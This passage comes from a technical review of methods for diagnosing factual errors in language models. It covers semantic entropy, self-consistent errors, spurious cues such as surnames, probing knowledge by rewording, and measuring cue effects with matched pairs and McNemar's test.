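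Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by mentioning different facts. The method splits the text into single claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and resamples the answers. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. The method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

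These experiments tested whether semantic entropy predicts that an answer is wrong, but someone diagnosing a known error needs to find out why it is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues infer from their scores that arbitrary errors are a principal category of mistake, because semantic entropy did better than a trained classifier that can also detect other kinds of error. The classifier may have been weak, though, and withholding the passages made arbitrary errors more likely.

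The models are now old, but the method is still in use. *Reliability Scales Inversely*, from July 2026, runs the original detector. The main practical objection has been that sampling and comparing answers takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor that needs less computation, in which Kossen and colleagues (2024) train probes to estimate the semantic entropy.

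### Errors that stay the same

Reducing the compute needed to measure semantic entropy doesn't help it detect a wrong answer that never changes. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for a correct answer repeated ten times.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they counted the error as self-consistent. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If the trend continues in newer models, resampling will detect a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

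Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors on three of these models and on Mistral-12B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Part of that drop was built into the experiment, because they selected the self-consistent errors for their agreement, so the results for other detectors are more informative. The AUROC of a score based on token probabilities fell from a range of 0.65 to 0.86 to a range of 0.46 to 0.63. When the model was asked whether its answer was true, the AUROC fell from a range of 0.67 to 0.85 to a range of 0.53 to 0.75. Classifiers trained on the models' activations held up better, but they still did worse on self-consistent errors in every comparison.

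Putting the same question to a second model can help reveal errors that the first model repeats. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama is about five times larger, so it may simply have answered more of the questions correctly. Even so, when two models each give a stable answer and the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because models trained on similar text can pick up the same misleading correlation.

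Tan and colleagues don't settle what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. A third possible cause is a spurious cue, which Wang and colleagues tested directly.

### The surname experiment

Wang and colleagues created 20,000 fictional people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. They included 50 differently worded descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people in the training text and kept others out for testing.

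The experiment's central variable is ρ, the strength of the link between surname and attribute. With probability ρ, a person gets the attribute value assigned to their surname. Otherwise the value is drawn at random from all the possibilities. With m possible values, the probability that a person has the value assigned to their surname is:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

If there are 100 cities, this is 1 per cent at ρ = 0 and about 90 per cent at ρ = 0.9. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would spread its guesses about a stranger over all the cities at ρ = 0, but would give the surname's city about nine times in ten at ρ = 0.9. Ten answers split nine to one have an entropy of only 0.33, although the model has no more information about that stranger than it had at ρ = 0.

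Wang and colleagues asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of invented people, whom they made by changing the middle names. A detector had to separate the two groups. They tried five:

| Detector | What it measures | Sign of a suspect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the tokens were, on average | High value |
| Logit entropy | How widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens | Wide spread |
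| Window entropy | The same spread within a short stretch of text | Wide spread |
| Attention score | A summary of how the network relates tokens to one another | High value |
| Linear probe | Patterns in the activations | The trained classifier marks the answer as false |

Perplexity is 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1. It is about 1.1 when each token has a probability of 0.9, and 10 when each has a probability of 0.1. A strong surname cue leads the model to give the guessed city a high probability, which keeps perplexity low.

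Some of the detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most did poorly at 0.9. The models' guesses about invented people also matched the surname's assigned value more often as ρ rose, which supports the claim that the cue drove the answers. These answers were therefore both cue-driven and ungrounded. The experiment doesn't cover cases where a cue overrides evidence the model has, as with the old address in the customer file.

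Confusion between similar names is unlikely to explain the whole effect. When only the middle name is changed, a model might confuse the invented person with the real entry who shares the other two names, and confidently repeat that person's birthplace. But the same decline appeared in a second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues trained an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the fictional people and tested it with randomly generated strangers.

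The cue can also be a question format. In another version, Wang and colleagues linked a fixed format to questions about a person's profession. Perplexity separated known from unknown people almost perfectly when there was no link, but failed badly as the link grew stronger.

Refusal training becomes less effective as ρ rises, and it also led models to refuse questions about people they knew. Wang and colleagues tested each model on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people, with similar names in both groups. At higher values of ρ, the models answered fewer questions about the known people correctly, and nearly all of this drop came from refusals rather than false answers. A strong cue thus made the models worse at telling known people from unknown ones, so they more often refused questions about known people and answered questions about unknown ones. Larger models did no better within the tested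 range of 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

None of the five detectors involves asking the model the same question again, so the surname experiment provides only indirect evidence about resampling. Wang and colleagues did resample when they tested larger models.

### Testing the claim on larger models

For these tests, they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Nobody outside the developers can set ρ in such models or read it off, so Wang and colleagues needed a substitute. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and measured how often the people, places and organisations in the question and answer occurred together on Wikipedia:

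J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

If 30 articles mention both and 120 mention at least one, J is 0.25. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by J. They then recorded the model's stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how many of its ten answers agreed. Both measures rose with J, and they conclude that strong associations make models more confident even when they are wrong.

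The confidence results don't establish this. Names also occur together because of true facts, as "Paris" and "France" do, so a high J doesn't by itself indicate a spurious cue. The averages also cover all the model's responses, right and wrong. If a model rates its confidence at 5 when it is right and at 2 when it is wrong, a group of questions with 80 per cent correct answers will average 4.4, and a group with 20 per cent correct will average 2.6. Average confidence rises with accuracy even though confidence in wrong answers stays at 2. If questions with a high J are easier, the reported pattern could arise in the same way.

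The detection results are stronger evidence. For the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, Wang and colleagues measured how well the five detectors separated right answers from wrong ones within each group. All five did worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest J. A difference in accuracy between groups wouldn't by itself produce this, because AUROC compares right and wrong answers in the same group. But the groups may differ in other ways, such as subject or the kind of answer required. The score also uses the model's most common answer, which is partly a matter of chance when the ten answers are scattered, and this could affect J.

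In one of their examples, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" had a J of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The phrase may well have misled the model, but the scores show only that the association exists. Testing whether it did would require removing the phrase and seeing whether the answer changes.

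### Why confidence cannot settle the matter

Wang and colleagues' theorem gives a more general reason to expect confidence-based detectors to fail. It applies to a form of regression, much simpler than a language model, that predicts the label of a new point from its similarity to training points. Every label is +1 or −1. In some regions, which represent the spurious cue, 99 per cent of points have the same label. Elsewhere, labels are random, with both values equally likely, so the system can only memorise them. The sign of the system's output is its answer, and the size of the output is its confidence. A detector flags any answer whose confidence is below a fixed threshold.

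The theorem covers systems that fit all their training points exactly and still predict new ones well. With enough data, their confidence about a new point is very likely to be near zero in the coin-toss region and about 0.98 or higher in the predictable regions. (The average label there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.) Any threshold below 0.98 will therefore flag the coin-toss guesses but miss the cue-based ones. A system that only memorised its training points would have zero confidence about every new point, which would make detection easy but the system useless for prediction.

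However, 99 per cent of the guesses in the predictable regions are correct. The theorem shows that confidence can't distinguish a memorised fact from a good guess, not that confident guesses are usually false. It extends to neural networks only under further assumptions, including that the networks are extremely wide. It also applies only to detectors that use confidence, so it doesn't rule out tests that change the input.

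### What variation and stability support

If the answers vary and none dominates at the level of detail the tester chose, the model may lack the fact, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for the same man. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes incompatible answers as a sign that the model lacks a stable underlying belief. But the model may still have relevant knowledge. In the sotorasib example, the correct protein variant was one of the two answers that kept appearing, so something the model had learned made it more likely. An ambiguous question can also produce varied answers, each correct under a different reading.

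Answers that vary when the question is repeated may still depend on a misleading cue. For example, a person's surname can limit a model's guesses about their birthplace to Russian cities without favouring any one city. Grouping the answers both by city and by country would reveal this pattern.

A stable wrong answer could come from a cue, a falsehood the model learned in training, or a fixed default such as 1 January for an unknown birthday. It could also come from an accurate reading of bad evidence, since a model that copies from an out-of-date price list will give the same wrong price every time. Resampling can't separate these causes because it leaves the cue and the evidence unchanged. Outside Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, none of these studies measured how often stable errors were caused by cues. Stability is therefore a reason to test for a cue but isn't enough to diagnose reliance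 on one.

Getting the same answer repeatedly also doesn't show that the answer has support. *HalluScan* interprets low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding", which may be reasonable on average over many questions but is unsafe for any single question. If a model reports a hairline fracture ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero whether or not the model received the X-ray.

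## Rewording the question to see whether the model has the knowledge

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to use it. Rewording the prompt can sometimes distinguish these cases, but repeating it can't. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital but answers Canberra when the user rewords the prompt to "Name the Australian capital", it probably learned the fact.

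The investigator has to know the right answer, and each new wording must keep the meaning without adding information. "Which city is Australia's capital?" is a fair rewording, but adding "inland" before "city" would make it unfair by ruling out Sydney.

### Errors with and without the knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, establish what a model knows before they look at its errors. They count any answer that doesn't match the reference as a hallucination. They write HK− for a hallucination where the model lacks the knowledge, and HK+ for one where it has the knowledge but still answers wrongly. Their procedure has two stages:

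1. Ask the question six times, each time after three example questions with correct answers. One attempt uses greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at every step, and the other five use a temperature of 0.5. If no attempt gives the right answer, the error is HK−. If all six do, the model has the knowledge. The researchers leave out everything in between.
2. Take the questions that the model got right six times and ask each one again after a different opening text. A wrong answer is now HK+.

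They tried four kinds of opening. One told the model to be accurate. Another asked for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother. The third, which contained spelling mistakes, told a story about a weak student who only needs to pass a test. The last gave three false answers as examples, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H.

The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the questions came from two general-knowledge collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Even the instruction to be accurate led to wrong answers on 4 to 12 per cent of the questions that a model had got right six times. Llama, for instance, gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses. The false examples led to wrong answers on 11 to 24 per cent of such questions.

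Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by adding a request for factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9 to 51 per cent of HK+ errors, depending on the model, the questions and the opening, but only about 1 to 3 per cent of HK− errors. Part of this gap is expected, because the models had already answered every HK+ question correctly under another prompt. Oddly, instructions to be accurate both caused errors and corrected them, so the change of wording itself may matter more than the content of the instruction.

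*HACK*, a later paper by the same group (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), checks the distinction without relying on prompts. It uses steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push it towards correct answers. Steering doesn't supply facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right one. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21 per cent of HK+ errors and 5 to 7 per cent of HK− errors. This gap supports the distinction, although most HK+ errors remained. The corrected HK− errors suggest that a model can fail six times and still have the fact.

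The knowledge labels depend only a little on the settings. When Simhi and colleagues varied the temperature, the number and length of the answers, and the example questions, pairs of set-ups agreed on 92 to 94 per cent of labels on average. Agreement was lowest, at about 80 per cent, when they gave no examples, and few users of a deployed model supply any. Labels from one model don't reliably apply to another, because two models mostly made different errors even on questions they both knew. The investigator therefore has to test the model that produced the wrong answer.

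### Confident errors despite knowledge

It is tempting to assume that a model that has the right answer will at least hesitate before giving a wrong one. *HACK* tests this by looking for what it calls certainty misalignment, which requires three conditions:

1. The model answers the original question correctly in all six attempts.
2. It answers wrongly when the question comes with a natural-sounding opening, such as a polite request for help.
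3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Wrong answers are naturally rare, and in early tests, keeping the natural proportions gave a lower threshold and more confident errors, so using equal numbers made the effect harder to find.

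They still found confident errors despite knowledge in every model they tested: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a basic and an instruction-trained version, and the larger Gemma-2-27B. Across the six smaller models, between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors made despite knowledge were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. An earlier version of the work, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), used only two openings and found 10 to 40 per cent.

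These are shares of errors, so confident errors make up a much smaller share of all answers. If a new opening makes a model fail on 10 per cent of the questions it knows, and 30 per cent of those failures are confident, the model fails confidently on 3 per cent of the questions it knows.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its certainty less informative. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-trained version, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

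The confident errors also recur across prompts. On Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two different groups of openings overlapped by 13 to 41 per cent on average, compared with 4 to 14 per cent for random sets of the same size. Something about these questions leads the model to the wrong answer under many prompts, though the experiment doesn't identify what. A confident and stable wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

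### Testing a single wrong answer

Simhi and colleagues start with questions that a model gets right and look for a prompt that makes it fail. An investigator with a wrong answer has to work in the other direction, as Kim and colleagues do. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA and put them to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B without any supporting documents. They varied three things:

- **Wording.** Each question had 30 paraphrases. A language model generated them, and the researchers checked that they kept the meaning and gave no hints.
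- **Instructions.** Three instructions asked for a short answer and nothing else. A fourth told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.
- **Decoding settings.** One was greedy. The other four combined a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 with a top-p of 0.80 or 0.95. Top-p restricts the random draw to the likeliest tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p.

Without the fourth instruction, there are 30 × 3 × 5 = 450 combinations for each question. If the model answers correctly under any of them, the error counts as a semantic illusion. If it never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, the error counts as expressed uncertainty rather than a confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense.

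The rule can be applied with far fewer than 450 attempts. Kim and colleagues compared the labels from smaller sets of paraphrases with those from all 30, using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With ten paraphrases, κ was about 0.8. The decoding setting also had little effect on the labels. Llama's labels agreed 85 per cent of the time across settings, although the text of its answers was identical only 34 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy decoding or a low temperature. A short test gives much the same labels as a long one, but both could be wrong about what the model knows.

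The invitation to say "I don't know" has a much larger effect. With ten paraphrases, the errors divided as follows:

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three plus the invitation | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Semantic illusions hardly change because a correct answer takes priority over an expression of doubt. Nearly all the change is from confabulation to expressed uncertainty. An investigator who uses only answer-only instructions will therefore see many confident errors that the model would have qualified if the prompt had allowed it. It makes sense to run the test separately with each set of instructions and report both results.

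Kim and colleagues then used the labels to compare 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some act while the model generates its answer, some check the answer afterwards, and some bring in outside knowledge. Methods based on uncertainty repaired 29.5 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9 per cent of the confabulations they detected. The gap remained when the labelling included the invitation, at 30.4 against 2.2 per cent. The repair rate for confabulations varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points around the mean of 3.9, so one or two methods probably account for most of the successful repairs.

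The few confabulations that remain after the invitation are also hard to detect. The uncertainty-based methods missed half of them, compared with about a third of confabulations under the answer-only instructions.

### When a lucky guess looks like knowledge

The main weakness of this test is that one correct answer counts as knowledge, even if it was a guess. If each guess has a probability p of being right and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one right answer in k attempts is:

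1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model doesn't have the fact but guesses right one time in ten. It has a 65 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, and a 96 per cent chance in 30. A tester who tries 30 wordings and treats one right answer as enough would almost always conclude that the model has the fact.

Requiring several correct answers helps, but how many depends on how easy the answer is to guess:

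| Chance that one guess is right | At least 1 right in 10 | At least 1 right in 30 | At least 4 right in 10 | At least 7 right in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a birthday) | 3% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 in 4 | 94% | over 99.9% | 22% | 65% |

Even one correct answer is fairly good evidence that the model knows a birthday, but on a question with four plausible answers, guessing would get about seven out of 30 right.

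This is a practical concern for Kim and colleagues' labels. For half of its semantic illusions, Gemma was right on no more than about 17 per cent of wordings, or roughly five out of 30. For Llama, the figure was about 13 per cent, or roughly four out of 30. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing right on each wording would have a 35 per cent chance of getting at least four out of 30 right. Random guessing can't explain most of these cases if the questions have hundreds of possible answers, as many trivia questions do. But a model that has narrowed the answer down to ten candidates could produce the same numbers without knowing which is right.

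An earlier paper by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024), uses stricter rules. They sampled five answers to each question and treated the model as knowing the fact if at least four were right and as not knowing it if none were. One to three right answers meant that the model had no clear preference for the correct one. A model that guesses right one time in ten gets at least four out of five only about once in 2,000 questions. An investigator can also adopt the middle category to avoid forcing an unclear result into "has the fact" or "lacks the fact".

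Strict rules can miss weak knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 17 per cent of attempts. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, its error will almost certainly count as a semantic illusion after 30 attempts. In Simhi and colleagues' six attempts, the model has a 33 per cent chance of never being right, which would make the same error HK−. Researchers should therefore report the number of correct answers and attempts along with the label.

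We rarely know in advance how likely a guess is to be right, but the model's wrong answers help us estimate it. If a model names ten cities about equally often over 30 wordings of a question, and one of those cities is right, nothing distinguishes the right answer from the others. If it gives the right city eight times and no other city more than twice, guessing is a poor explanation.

If a new wording gets the right answer once, the investigator can check whether it was a lucky guess by running the same wording ten more times in new conversations and counting only the new answers. A model that guesses right one time in ten will get four or more of these right only about 1 per cent of the time. This works only if the answers can vary. With greedy decoding, a model will usually repeat a lucky guess, so the investigator should make small further changes to the successful wording instead.

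It also helps to repeat the original prompt as many times as there are rewordings. If the right answer turns up equally often, the rewordings helped only by providing extra attempts. Published results don't settle whether rewording works better than repetition. In *HACK*, Llama-3.1-8B got some questions right in all six attempts, but only 7 to 10 per cent of the rest right even once. Kim and colleagues recovered 62 per cent of errors by rewording, which suggests that it finds answers that repetition misses. But they made many more attempts, and their models and questions only partly matched those in *HACK*.

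Kim and colleagues also checked for hints by measuring how much each paraphrase changed the probability of the correct answer. The typical change was close to zero. The paraphrases therefore gave few hints, but a typical one also did no better than the original question, so some recoveries may have come simply from asking more often.

The same doubt applies to the repair rates. A method that makes the model answer again gives it another chance to be right, which helps with a semantic illusion but rarely with an error the model has made on every attempt. Kim and colleagues' comparison would be stronger if it included a method that only asked the question again.

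A model can meet any of these thresholds by guessing from a cue that happens to point to the right answer. Suppose nine in ten people with a certain surname were born in the same city. A model that always names that city will score six out of six for nine in ten of them, without having learned anything about them individually. To check for this, the investigator can ask about an invented person with the same surname. If the model names the city just as readily, its correct answers about real people are not evidence that it knows where they were born.

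### Facts that a model has but does not produce

Failure under every wording doesn't prove that the fact is missing. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls knowledge hidden when a model encodes it internally but doesn't express it in its output. The study measures knowledge by whether the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones:

K = pairs ranked in the right order / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

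The ranking needs a score for each answer, such as the probability that the model assigns to it. Two correct answers and three incorrect ones form six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A model that ranks five of these pairs in the right order has a K of about 0.83. For each question, the researchers generated 1,000 answers and had a language model mark them against the reference answer.

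They found strong signs of hidden knowledge. In the most extreme cases, a model ranked the correct answer perfectly but almost never produced it, even over very many samples. Ten rewordings would be very unlikely to reveal such a fact. However, recognising a right answer is easier than producing it, and hidden knowledge doesn't help a user who needs the answer.

When the investigator can see only the model's output, the nearest substitute is to ask the model to choose from a list of possible answers. This does more than reword the question, because the list contains the answer. Kim and colleagues raise the same concern about one of their 14 methods, which ranks candidate answers. A model that lacks the fact will also guess correctly about a quarter of the time when given four options, so the investigator should repeat the question with the options in different orders and with different wrong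 answers.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that leading models now lack facts less often than they fail to recall them, at least on its own benchmark. The researchers used four million responses from 13 models to estimate whether each model had encoded each fact and how easily it could recall it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Many errors that looked like missing knowledge were failures of recall. Recall failed more often for obscure facts and for reversed questions, as when a model can name a person's mother but can't name the mother's child.

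The models could recall some facts only when they generated reasoning before answering, which the researchers call thinking. If a deployed model has a setting for this, the investigator should include it among the variations, since more reasoning adds no outside information. The investigator can also ask the question in reverse. A correct answer shows that the model has learned the fact, which can support a diagnosis of failed recall. But the reversed question may contain the answer to the original, so it doesn't count as a fair rewording.

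These findings affect how far the older results apply, because Simhi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards, most with 7 to 12 billion parameters. If a leading model fails to give a well-documented fact under ten wordings, it may well have the knowledge but fail to recall it. A private or very obscure fact may never have been in the model's training data, and the figure of 95 to 98 per cent does not apply to it.

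### Errors that survive every wording

An error may also persist through every rewording because each one keeps the misleading cue. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology experiments in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. A language model might make the same mistake. Any faithful paraphrase has to mention Moses, because replacing him with Noah would change the question. If the model answers "two" every time and never expresses doubt, Kim and colleagues' rule classifies the error as a confabulation, the label meant for knowledge that is absent or inaccessible.

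Asking for the underlying fact separately can show why the model made the mistake. If the model correctly answers "Who built the ark?", it has the fact but failed to apply it to the question about Moses. This test requires a fact that the investigator can isolate from the original question, so it doesn't work when the question asks only for a single fact, such as a birthplace.

If the model answers a question wrongly in every wording tried, rewording can't show whether it never learned the fact, can't recall it, learned a falsehood or is following the same cue each time. Seeing whether the wrong answers vary between wordings doesn't settle this either, just as it doesn't when the same prompt is repeated.

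Sometimes a rewording removes the cue by accident. For example, a paraphrase of Wang and colleagues' question about Sarita Adve might call her a "researcher" instead of a "computer scientist". If the model then names the right society, the original phrase may have been the misleading cue. Keeping every wording is useful because those that succeeded can be compared with those that failed. This comparison can only suggest a cue, though, because paraphrases usually change several words and the sentence structure at once.

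## Changing the suspected cue

A cue edit changes only the suspected cue, unlike most rewordings, and keeps the correct answer the same. If the wrong answer becomes much rarer after the edit, the model was relying on the cue.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by a number called "max", rounds the result down and adds a number called "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b". Renaming them doesn't change how the code works, so the original names had misled the model. Missing evidence can't explain the error, because the prompt contained the code both times.

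### Finding candidate cues

An investigator can start by collecting similar errors and looking for features they share. It helps to compare these errors with correct answers to similar questions, because a feature that is just as common in the correct answers is unlikely to explain the errors.

People who know the subject can suggest further candidate cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions medical models that relied on hospital identifiers, and a model that predicted sheet metal quality from production speed when it should have used the forces applied to the metal. A radiologist or a factory engineer may think of such cues sooner than a programmer.

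Known biases in datasets are another source of suspected cues. Many of them come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

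They also automate the search. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The software keeps a pattern only if it is linked with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then looks at examples that contain the pattern but for which the linked label is wrong. A classifier that relies on the pattern will choose that label unusually often on these examples. For the surname cue, the equivalent check would be asking about real people with "-kov" surnames who were born outside Russia.

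This check still doesn't prove reliance, because those examples may differ in other ways, so Ravuru and Srivastava finish by editing the cues. They trained two small text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same data. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six. Patterns linked to contradiction that misled BERT had no effect on RoBERTa. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar difference within one kind of system, an agent that can search the web or run code. After training in which factual questions carried a fake web-index label, the agent searched more on maths problems with that label. The paper's measure of unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 on one set of problems and 39.2 on another. Adding code-related cues to maths questions during training, in the same proportion, changed the corresponding measure on factual questions by between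 −0.3 and +3.8. Training on a correlation therefore doesn't always lead a model to rely on it.

Leading language models are quite good at suggesting causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave two Claude Opus models descriptions of four odd behaviours whose causes other researchers had published, and asked for five possible explanations of each. For each behaviour, each model included the published cause in its first three suggestions in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The test covered only four behaviours, and their causes were not very surprising. A full investigation, in which a model proposes causes and runs 5 to 15 editing experiments, cost only about $1 to $2, plus the cost of running the model under test.

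### Building matched pairs

A matched pair is two prompts that differ only in the cue. In Wang and colleagues' question about Sarita Adve, an investigator could delete "computer scientist", because her name already identifies her. In the question about Moses and the ark, the investigator could replace Moses with Napoleon, since neither took animals on the ark. If the model answers "two" for Moses but not for Napoleon, the resemblance between Moses and Noah probably misled it.

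Each edit needs one check that the cue is gone and another that the correct answer hasn't changed. Ravuru and Srivastava use code for the first check and, for the second, a different language model from the one that wrote the edit. For a small set of pairs, a person who hasn't seen the answers can do both.

It also helps to make a control edit, a similar change that should have no effect. If replacing a Russian-sounding surname changes the answers, replacing one neutral surname with another shows how much of that change any new name would cause.

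Before running the test, the investigator should decide which answers count as following the cue. Karvonen and colleagues write one yes-or-no question about the behaviour, such as whether the response misstates the function's range, and apply it unchanged to every batch of responses. People who write the rule after seeing the results may disagree over borderline answers or choose the version that favours their theory.

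Finally, each prompt should go into a new conversation, and the two versions should run in random order. If all the original prompts run on Monday and all the edited ones on Tuesday, an unannounced change to the model overnight could look like an effect of the cue.

### Calculating the cue effect

The cue effect is the difference between two rates:

cue effect = rate of the cue-aligned wrong answer with the cue − rate of the same wrong answer without it

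A cue-aligned answer is the one that the cue favours, such as "Russia" for a surname ending in "-kov".

The following numbers are invented. An investigator makes up 200 people and asks a model for each person's birthplace twice, once with a "-kov" surname and once with a neutral one. The rest of the prompt stays the same. The correct answer is always "not known", because none of these people exist. The model answers "Russia" 78 times with the cue surname and 18 times with the neutral one:

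| | "Russia" with the neutral surname | Any other answer with the neutral surname | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Russia" with the cue surname** | 14 | 64 | 78 |
| **Any other answer with the cue surname** | 4 | 118 | 122 |
| **Total** | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The cue effect is 78/200 − 18/200 = 0.39 − 0.09 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. The same figure comes from the pairs in which the answer changed. The cue surname moved the answer to "Russia" in 64 pairs and away from it in 4, so the effect is (64 − 4)/200.

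With b for the pairs that move towards the cue, c for those that move away and n for all pairs, the standard error is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(68 − 18) / 200 ≈ 0.035

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 23 to 37 points. McNemar's test checks whether the changes in the two directions are too unequal to be chance:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 68 ≈ 53

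If the cue had no effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. A value of 53 is therefore very strong evidence that the surname matters.

The surname may not have caused all 78 "Russia" answers, because in 14 pairs the model gave that answer with either surname. Some of those people may have had Russian-sounding first names, or the model may sometimes guess Russia for other reasons. An investigator who wants to explain the answer about Anton Brelkov has to run that particular pair.

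A large cue effect also doesn't mean removing the cue makes the model answer correctly. Suppose 150 of the 182 other answers with a neutral surname name another country and 32 are "not known". Then the model still states a birthplace for 168 of the 200 invented people. Removing the cue mostly changes which country it names, and the output remains ungrounded.

### Separating the effect from random variation

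Because sampling is random, a single pair of answers proves little. If the surname made no difference and the answer was "Russia" on 39 per cent of runs for everyone, two runs for the same person would disagree 2 × 0.39 × 0.61 ≈ 48 per cent of the time, or for about 95 of the 200 people. Random sampling alone could therefore produce as many as the 68 changed answers observed.

The direction of the changes is much more informative. Random variation should produce about as many changes towards "Russia" as away from it. If each of the 68 changes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split as uneven as 64 to 4 would be less than one in a trillion. An investigator can also measure random variation by sending the same version twice and counting how many answers change.

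Running each version several times gives a better estimate of how often the model answers wrongly for each person. The investigator should calculate the difference between the two versions' error rates for each person, then average those differences across people. Treating five runs for each of 200 people as 1,000 independent cases makes the confidence interval too narrow.

Someone investigating one wrong answer may have only one pair. They can then run each version 30 times, as in the test of the random-number function. If the wrong answer appears half the time in both versions, the two rates will differ by more than about 25 points by chance roughly one time in twenty. With ten runs of each, the margin is about 44 points. Karvonen and colleagues treat a change of at least 50 points as an effect and one of at most 15 points as no effect, and exclude the cases in between from their evaluation.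 These limits are sensible for 30 runs, although an investigator who uses them can miss smaller real effects. Nor can the investigator use them to confirm the cause of a rare error, since an error that occurs 30 per cent of the time can't fall by 50 points.

Testing many cues makes false alarms likely. If 20 cues have no effect but each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to have one, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to. Researchers should therefore rerun an edit that seems to work and count only the new answers. Karvonen and colleagues had a model rebuild each edit from a short description, and about 90 per cent of the results replicated.

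### Experiments on sentence pairs

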